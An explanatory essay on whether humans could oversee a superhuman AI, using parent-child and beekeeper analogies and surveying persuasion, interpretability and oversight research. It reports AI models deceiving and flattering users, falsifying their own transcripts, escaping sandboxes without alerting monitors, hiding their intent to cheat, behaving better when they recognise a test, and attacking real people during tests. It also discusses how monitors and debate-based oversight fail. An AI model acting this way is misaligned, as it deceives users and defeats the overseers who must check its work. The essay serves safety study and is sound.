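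In England and Wales, the law also guards against overprotective care. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision. People set that standard with ordinary adults in mind. An AI that measured capacity by its own abilities could judge that every human needed a guardian, so people would have to set the standard in advance and ensure that the AI kept to it.

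Ordinary parents are under outside pressure too. Harrison Dupré notes that Hinton mentioned the social pressure on mothers to care for their children. Relatives and neighbours watch parents, and the state can take a child away, so Hinton's example doesn't show what instinct achieves alone. The adults who restrain a bad parent are also about as capable as the parent, whereas human courts would be less capable than a superhuman AI. Hinton's plan for good AI mothers to police the bad ones would restore that rough equality, but only if the good ones were at least as powerful as the bad ones and could recognise them in time.

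### When AI is the child

Hinton told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." But he also compares AI to a child that people are raising. In New York he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and argued that developers should choose training data just as carefully. The idea of AI as a child goes back at least to 1950, when Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it.

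In this version people are the stronger side only for a while, and the conclusion is that they should use their early influence well. The maternal analogy describes how a grown AI should feel towards people, but not how to make it feel that way. Someone can accept either comparison and reject the other. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik uses the story of a digital child to explain what AI still can't do (Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*), so her comparison is about intelligence, not who controls whom.

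Comparing AI development to raising a child assumes that the AI, like a child, is disposed to respond to good treatment. Human brains evolved among other people, and most children become attached to whoever cares for them. Good treatment works through these dispositions. Hinton's other comparison, with a tiger cub, is much less hopeful because a cub raised by a loving family still grows into a tiger. Developers can't assume that an AI will respond to kindness as a child does. But they choose its design as well as its training, so they have far more influence over its nature than parents have over a child's.

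If AI is the child, the relation that matters most comes later, when the child is stronger than its ageing parents. This comparison fits AI better than the maternal one because the stronger side owes its existence to the weaker, and the weaker side consists of adults with their own wishes and habits, who may resent being managed. But it is less reassuring. Many people care devotedly for their ageing parents, but such care is rare in other animals, and natural selection favours it much less because old parents will have few or no more children. Some governments don't rely on affection to ensure it. A 1995 law in Singapore lets elderly parents claim support from their children, and China has legally required grown children to visit their parents since 2013.

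## Manipulability: adults and children, beekeepers and bees

Laws like these can make a grown child pay, but a daughter who looks after her ageing father can also influence his decisions. Suppose she wants him to leave her the whole house instead of half. She could use force by moving the pen in his hand. She could trade by offering to nurse him in return, or use rational persuasion by reminding him that her brother has already had his share in cash. Or she could manipulate him by falsely claiming that her brother plans to sell the house while their father still lives there. Manipulation changes someone's beliefs or choices by means that bypass their judgement, and manipulability is how easily one party can do this to another.

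According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it, while manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, openness and the person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes examples that don't require lying, such as nagging, playing on a fear, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice.

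Force requires no particular ability in the weaker side. Trade works only if the weaker side understands an offer, and rational persuasion works only if it can weigh reasons. Manipulation requires some response that the stronger side can trigger, and even insects have such responses.

### The heir and her employees

The child in Cotra's story has to hire someone to run her company, invest her fortune and make the decisions a parent would, such as where she goes to school. Her wealth attracts applicants with all sorts of motives, and she can't see their résumés or check their references. Cotra divides them into saints, who want to look after her long-term interests; sycophants, who will do whatever makes her happy now or fits the letter of her instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

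An eight-year-old choosing an adult to run the company could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but she can't tell a good plan from one that merely sounds good. She could choose the adult whose decisions are most like hers, but he would then run the company with an eight-year-old's judgement, or he could be a schemer who pretended to share it until he got the job. She could also give several applicants a trial period and keep the one who made her happiest or put the most money in her account, but a sycophant or a schemer could arrange either. By the time she is old enough to see her mistake, she may have no money left and no power to undo it.

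The story depends on three premises: the child can't judge the work, the adults know what pleases her, and some of them want the company. The third matters only for the schemers, since a sycophant could ruin her without wanting anything she owns. Cotra's example is an AI financial adviser that earns approval when its customers seem to be making money. It might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, which appear to earn excellent returns until they collapse.

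The first premise holds for some kinds of work but not others. An eight-year-old who couldn't build a bicycle can still tell whether one works. Similarly, mathematicians used proof checkers to certify the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although nobody had read it through. People are more like the heir when they depend on advice whose results take years to appear, such as advice on investing a pension or reforming a school system.

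Cotra also removes every trusted adult from the story, and the case of Jackie Coogan shows how much that matters. Coogan became a film star at six in Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid* (1921) and earned an estimated three to four million dollars as a child, but his mother and stepfather spent nearly all of it. He sued them in 1938 and recovered only about $126,000. The scandal led California to pass a law the next year that let courts set aside part of a child performer's earnings. Adults outside the family wrote that law, and they understood money as well as his parents did.

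### Does a wider gap make the weaker side easier to steer?

The heir's story suggests that a mind is easier to steer the further it falls behind. If so, bees should be extremely easy to steer, and in one respect they are. Before opening a hive, a beekeeper puffs smoke into it. The bees fill up on honey, probably because a colony that smells fire may have to abandon its nest and can take only what it carries. Smoke also makes their antennae less sensitive to the scent that spreads alarm through the hive. Kirk Visscher and colleagues measured this effect in 1995 and found that the antennae recovered within about 20 minutes.

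Smoke calms nearly every colony, and bees don't learn that it's a trick. But a beekeeper can't use it to make them guard a garden or leave the hive on a chosen day. People can deceive ants too, by mixing sugar with a slow poison that the workers carry back to the nest and share. In both cases people can only exploit responses that the insects already have.

Chimpanzees and toddlers can be influenced in more ways, but not by an argument they can't follow. A parent can distract a two-year-old with a toy but can't get her to bed by warning that she will be tired tomorrow. False account statements from Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund fooled banks, charities and thousands of private investors because they could understand what the statements said. A chimpanzee couldn't be defrauded this way because it wouldn't understand the statements.

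Some parents tell small children that an ice-cream van plays its tune when it has run out of ice cream. The lie works only on a child who has learned to talk. In 2010 the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues reported an experiment in which an adult misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. The children soon learned to look in the other container when she put an arrow on the wrong one, but they kept believing her when she told them the wrong place in words.

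Manipulability has at least two parts that can vary independently: how reliably a method works, and how many different things it can make the target do. Smoke is very reliable but does little more than calm the bees. Adults are much harder to predict, but anyone who shares a language with them can try to give them a false belief about a war, a medicine or a colleague's plans. As children grow up, they become open to new kinds of deception, but they also learn to doubt what people tell them and to resist the old kinds. A wider gap in ability therefore doesn't simply make the weaker side easier to manipulate.

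The language that makes trade possible also makes this kind of manipulation possible. A householder who could promise ants honey in the garden could also promise it when there was none. The comparisons with ants and with children point to different dangers. If AI related to people as people relate to ants, it might flood their valley, but it could not talk them into opening the dam. An AI that related to people as an adult does to a child could warn them, bargain with them and lie to them. AI systems already speak human languages, so the comparison with children fits better here. An AI whose thoughts no person could follow could still manipulate people, because it would need to explain only the reasons it had made up for them.

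### How far AI changes people's minds

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The most persuasive standard model, a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41–52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. The researchers contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36–42% of the effect remained.

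*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as newer models. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

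| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

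AI seems to have won by saying more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. An adult steers a child partly by knowing what that child likes and fears, but in the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to helped very little, adding less than half a point.

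The total number of claims an AI made predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when an AI was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had argued against the theory. This fits the definition of manipulation, since people thought they were weighing real evidence when the AI had distorted or invented it. However, later corrections undid the damage, and telling a model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

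The evidence on whether more capable models persuade better is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, another 10 points would take nearly two million times as much computing power. But later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about 3 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. With extra training for persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop did about as well as the older version of GPT-4o. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were clearly more persuasive, while weak ones often hardened people's original views. A future AI could therefore improve faster than the trend in size suggests.

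*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign advertisements. Conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. However, the AI also had more time to make its case, since it wrote about 600 words to each person and the video lasted a minute at most.

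Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their team contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

All these people had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant for eight weeks. One group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those with an ordinary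 assistant had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were about 21 percentage points and 1 point. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The rest usually got a couple of sentences of it in a conversation about something else. On average, the group found its assistant slightly more biased than other users found theirs, and was less willing to keep using it.

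Velez and colleagues had told the assistant to be discreet, so a company willing to risk discovery could probably achieve more. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) fits their result: it looks outside the laboratory and finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on the scale the experiments suggest.

AI is already superhuman at persuasion in the sense that it beats the best people researchers have found. Yet it temporarily shifts an average person's view by 13 points on a 100-point scale, a much weaker effect than smoke has on bees. As in chess, there may be a limit to how much greater skill can achieve. But the experiments may understate the danger, because they tested short conversations or brief remarks about politics. The heir's chief executive would have years to persuade her, and would control much of what she saw and heard.

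### Flattery

Flattery is closer to a beekeeper's smoke than argument is, because it can work on people without giving them any reason to change their minds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

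In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate test with imagined quarrels, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect.

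This is good evidence for Cotra's second premise. The models didn't need to know people well to please them, and if developers reward whatever users like, training will favour sycophants much as the heir's trial period would. It isn't evidence of schemers, because a schemer has to persuade people of things they don't already want to believe, though the trust gained through flattery would make that easier.

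Adults do notice flattery when it is crude enough, though a child might simply enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

### What adults can do that children cannot

Adults can learn to be suspicious without detecting any particular trick. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 participants a few sentences warning that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present facts selectively. The warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by about half. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. Bees can't use such a warning, and the three-year-olds in Jaswal's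 experiment kept trusting an adult who had already misled them.

People also seem less guarded with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Cheng's team found no such difference, perhaps because people have no reason to argue with someone who agrees with them.

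Nobody can check 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation, but adults rarely have to decide that quickly. They can take a day to think, look things up or ask a friend. They have also passed laws that protect them from persuasive sellers by giving them time to reconsider. In the European Union, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days and get a refund. Organisations make important decisions harder to rush by requiring more than one person to approve them, so a manipulator has to fool several people.

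These defences sometimes fail. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned American regulators from 2000 onwards that Madoff's returns were impossible, but the fraud lasted until 2008, when clients asked for more money back than Madoff could pay. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message asking for secret payments and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's finance chief and other colleagues, and he paid out about $25 million. He had consulted others, as a careful adult should, but criminals had used AI to fake everyone else on the call.

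People might also use one AI to check another. *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines a version of this in which a third party oversees a conversation to limit hostile persuasion. Cotra reports that optimists would reward AIs for exposing each other's bad behaviour, so that even a sycophant would have a reason to inform on a schemer. Pessimists reply that schemers don't care about approval, and that once they were jointly stronger than people, they would gain more by cooperating with each other.

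An AI that could never persuade most people might only need to persuade one who could give it money or access. Yudkowsky tried to illustrate this in 2002 by playing an AI that could only type, while volunteers who had promised to keep it locked up played its guards. He talked the first two into letting him out, then won one of three later games. He never released the transcripts, so nobody can judge how he did it or whether it would work on a trained guard. A sensible organisation would also require more than one person to approve the AI's release.

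The heir could use most of these defences if she had independent people to turn to, but the person she hires also chooses her school and could choose her other advisers. Adults who got their news, second opinions and fact-checking from copies of a single AI would be in much the same position.

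## Legibility: which side can read the other

Legibility is how well one party can tell from outside what another believes, wants and plans. The child heir in Cotra's story could hire safely if she could see what each applicant really wanted. One party can be legible to the other without the reverse being true. The more legible the child is to an adult, the more easily he can manipulate her, but she can catch him sooner if she can read him well.

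The comparisons with animals and children assume that the stronger side understands the weaker side and is not understood in return. People supposedly understand ants and gorillas, while the ants know nothing about the dam and the gorillas know nothing about the logging company. If AI fits this pattern, it will foresee every human countermeasure, and people will learn of its plans only when it carries them out.

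### How well people read ants, apes and babies

Biologists can read some insects well. In 1958 Edward O. Wilson and colleagues dabbed live ants with oleic acid, which dead ants give off, and nestmates carried the dabbed ants to the refuse heap even though they were still moving. Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee returning from food dances at an angle that shows the food's direction relative to the sun, and that a longer run in the dance means the food is farther away. An observer with a protractor and a stopwatch can tell roughly where the bee has been. But people, though far more intelligent than bees, kept them for thousands of years without understanding the dance, and working it out took years of experiments.

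Apes are much more like us, but people still misread them. A chimpanzee that seems to grin is usually frightened or submissive, but greeting cards have long presented the expression as a smile. In 2014 Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne identified 19 meanings in the gestures of wild chimpanzees in Uganda, mainly by recording which response made an animal stop gesturing. In a later online test, thousands of untrained people chose the right meaning of an ape's gesture a little over half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing. Psychologists have been arguing since 1978 about whether chimpanzees understand that others have beliefs.

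Adults are not very good at reading babies either. In 2023 Nicolas Mathevon's group in France reported that neither a computer program nor human listeners could reliably tell from a cry whether a baby was hungry, uncomfortable or alone. A much worse misreading lasted into the 1980s, when many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies hardly felt pain. Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues showed in 1987 that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications. The doctors' greater intelligence had not enabled them to recognise the babies' pain without the right measurements.

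### What animals and children read in people

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching for a slight head movement that people made when he reached the right number. Hans's owner didn't know he was making the movement, and Pfungst found it hard to stop making it himself even after he discovered it.

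Dogs find hidden food by following a person's pointing finger, and they do this better than chimpanzees. In a 2022 experiment in Belfast, four dogs had to pick out the sweat and breath samples a person gave after stressful mental arithmetic from those the same person gave before it. They were right in nearly 94% of 720 trials. Chimpanzees can also tell some intentions apart. Josep Call and colleagues reported in 2004 that chimpanzees lost patience sooner with a person who teased them with food than with one who kept clumsily dropping it.

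These animals read moods and immediate intentions from faces, bodies and smells. None of them could discover that people plan to build a road next year. Children eventually can, because they learn to talk and, by about five, usually understand that someone can hold a false belief.

If people relied only on the kinds of cues dogs use, they would read an AI worse than dogs read people, because an AI gives few of those cues. It has no face or sweat, and its words resemble human ones because it learned from human text. A cheerful tone is some evidence of how an exhausted friend feels, because the friend would find it hard to fake, but a model can produce any tone with equal ease.

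### Reading, rerunning and copying an AI

People also have other ways to read an AI system, which no gorilla has had with a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower term than legibility. It defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

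The most accessible evidence is what the model writes. Many AI systems work through a problem in text before they answer or act, and developers can read this text, called the chain of thought. They can also keep records on a scale that no field biologist could match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, carried out after Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic had a complete record, but its first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident in the rest.

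Developers can also look inside. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers (activations) to the next. Anyone with access to the model can record them all, but the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator from two copies of the model. The first copy, V, turns an activation a into a description in words. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring

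R(V(a)) as close as possible to a.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. In one audit, they revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but hadn't written that down. However, the training rewards only good reconstructions, not true descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have improved another tool, which shows the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

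A developer can even suppress such a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. An interviewer can't do the same with a job applicant's knowledge that she is being interviewed.

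People can also run an AI from the same starting point as often as they like, so they can question one copy and watch what another does, which is impossible with a human suspect. During a security test run by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and put the model through it repeatedly. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. They also asked it whether an attack would harm real people, and it often attacked in the same situations in which it said that an attack would harm them.

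### Does access make AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known optimistic argument from this access in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Parents and animal trainers can only reward or punish what they see, and they can't reach into a brain and adjust it. Yet most children turn out reasonably decent and most dogs don't bite. Developers can read and change every number in an AI. Training does this by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the model's errors and then moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces the errors. In symbols,

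θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, L for its errors in training and η for the size of the step.

Belrose and Pope add that developers can try a technique on thousands of copies of an AI and reset the ones that go wrong, which would be impossible or monstrous with children. They also argue that a secret plan to betray people would need some machinery inside the network, which gradient descent would tend to repurpose for something that improves the training score. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

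Critics reply that people can change every number in an AI model without knowing what the numbers mean. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986 and still can't derive most of the worm's behaviour from it. The largest AI models have at least hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

The critics' other main reply concerns what gradient descent responds to. Suppose that one version of a model wants what its developers want, while another wants something else but behaves well because it expects that to pay. If both give the same answers on every training example, then

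L(θ₁) = L(θ₂),

and training has no reason to prefer the first. Belrose and Pope can answer that the second has to spend effort on pretending, which should cost it something. That may be true, but the cost could be very small. An employee who dislikes her company doesn't have to remind herself of it all day to do good work.

Critics also doubt that successes with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. A system that can't tell a simulation from the real world will show its aims in either, but one that can may hide them until it is out of the simulation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

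Belrose and Pope are right that no parent or trainer has ever had such tools, and the tools should make it much easier to correct a known fault. They help less with a fault that never affects the score, and using them carelessly can also make things worse. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote that it meant to cheat on a programming task. It went on cheating but largely stopped writing about it. Training had made the model harder to read, a trade-off parents also face when children learn not to confess.

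### How well people could read AI in late 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to fully explain how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. The team has found a complete account difficult and now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success translating internal activity into words, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

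One of Lindsey's reasons for urgency is that models increasingly think without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they rarely kept this up over tens of thousands of words.

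AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some have weakened faster than AISI expected in May, when it published *Loss of Oversight*, a warning that drew on interviews with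 25 experts.

Investigators don't always use the access they could have. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and that, as far as their reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations. The agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. But reading what the agents wrote would still have helped. OpenAI said its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

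### Tests that the AI recognises

In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This doesn't mean it always concluded it was, or acted differently as a result. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that the suspicion influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much.

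In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of how agents behave. The line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's publicly available model, from 34% to 7%. It hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one task for this comparison and calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a model that recognises a test will look more honest than it is.

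A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5, for example, treated the idea that its targets were simulated as permission to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence even if the model's stated belief was that nobody involved was real.

Field biologists also study subjects that react to being watched, though their problem is milder. Wild gorillas flee or threaten when people first approach, so researchers visit the same group day after day until the animals ignore them, which often takes two years or more. AI models are instead becoming harder to study, because more capable models are better at noticing that someone is studying them.

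In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but listed as a limitation that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing.

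Their reason for agreeing gives little hope that people could read a superhuman AI. The conclusion depends on limited abilities, so it will no longer hold as those abilities grow, and it is weak evidence about whether people could detect a danger from a more capable system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra makes the more general criticism that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on a company's tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them.

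### Weak judges of strong systems

Nobody can yet test whether people could supervise a superhuman AI, but researchers can give a weak supervisor a stronger system and measure how well it does. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2023 with two language models. They trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on questions with correct answers. It then labelled new questions, with many mistakes, and they trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. They measured how much of the gap the weak supervisor had closed:

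(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If accuracy were 60% for the weak model, 70% for GPT-4 with weak labels and 80% for GPT-4 with correct labels, the result would be 10/20, or half the gap.

GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor. It had already learned a lot about the tasks, so the flawed labels mostly showed it which task to do. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks with the weakest supervisor. Simple training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is closer to what developers need when they train an AI to behave well.

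Burns and colleagues point out two ways the real problem differs from their experiment. The small model's mistakes may have been hard for GPT-4 to imitate, but human mistakes would be very familiar to a superhuman AI, which could learn to reproduce them. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superhuman AI might need to do things that no human has done or described.

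A second approach has two strong systems argue against each other before a weak judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. Chess shows why it might work. A direct proof that White can force a win must give an answer to every possible reply. If Black has 30 possible replies at each of 20 turns, there are 30²⁰ lines of play, far more than anyone could check. In a debate, White's advocate names a move, the opponent picks the most damaging reply, and they continue in this way. The judge needs to follow only the single line they produce. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in the class NP from one side's proof, but with two perfect debaters the judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

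Irving and colleagues tried the idea on a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. In one condition, two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels to reveal, each arguing for a different digit. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tried it with text. Their debaters had read a story, and the judge, who had not, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The judge could see only the arguments and verified quotations.

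| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sees six pixels of a digit | 59% | 89% |
| Weaker language model that has not read the story | 48% | 76% |
| Person who has not read the story | 60% | 88% |

In Khan's experiment, the debaters' advantage over the judge was mostly information. A judge who read the story could have answered the questions herself, whereas a gorilla shown a logging contract still could not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore also tested debates on questions where the judge had all the information but reasoned less well than the debaters. Debate still worked better than hearing from a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone.

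Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest person in a debate could build an argument with so many steps that the honest opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. The judge then had no way to decide. A proof checker would catch the error in a mathematical argument, but nobody has one for arguments about whether a new drug or a change in the law is safe.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and gave them Elo ratings. They calculated that oversight of a system rated 400 points above the first overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time when the task was to find a hidden flaw in a program. These figures already assume the best possible chain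 of intermediate AIs, each overseeing the next. The gap between Magnus Carlsen and the best chess programs is more than 400 points.

All these experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell when the judge was wrong, but people supervising a superhuman AI often wouldn't know them. The strong systems in the experiments also weren't pursuing their own aims over months or waiting for a good moment to act. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes to narrow the gap by training an AI on a very large number of experiments with another AI, so that it can answer questions such as whether the other AI has a goal it wouldn't admit to. Such an overseer could be much better informed than any human judge, but people would have to know whether to trust it.

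### What AI can tell about people

AI systems learn about people from an enormous amount of human writing, including letters, confessions and arguments. A simple program can learn about them from much less. In 2015 Wu Youyou and colleagues asked volunteers to fill in a personality questionnaire and had a program predict their answers from their Facebook likes. With ten likes, the program predicted the answers better than a colleague did, with 70 better than a friend or flatmate, and with about 300 better than a husband or wife.

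Language models can infer personal details about people from ordinary text. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer details such as a person's home town, income and sex from Reddit comments. Its first guess matched human investigators' labels up to 85% of the time, and the investigators took about 240 times as long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that models form internal representations of a user's gender or occupation when the conversation allows them to infer it.

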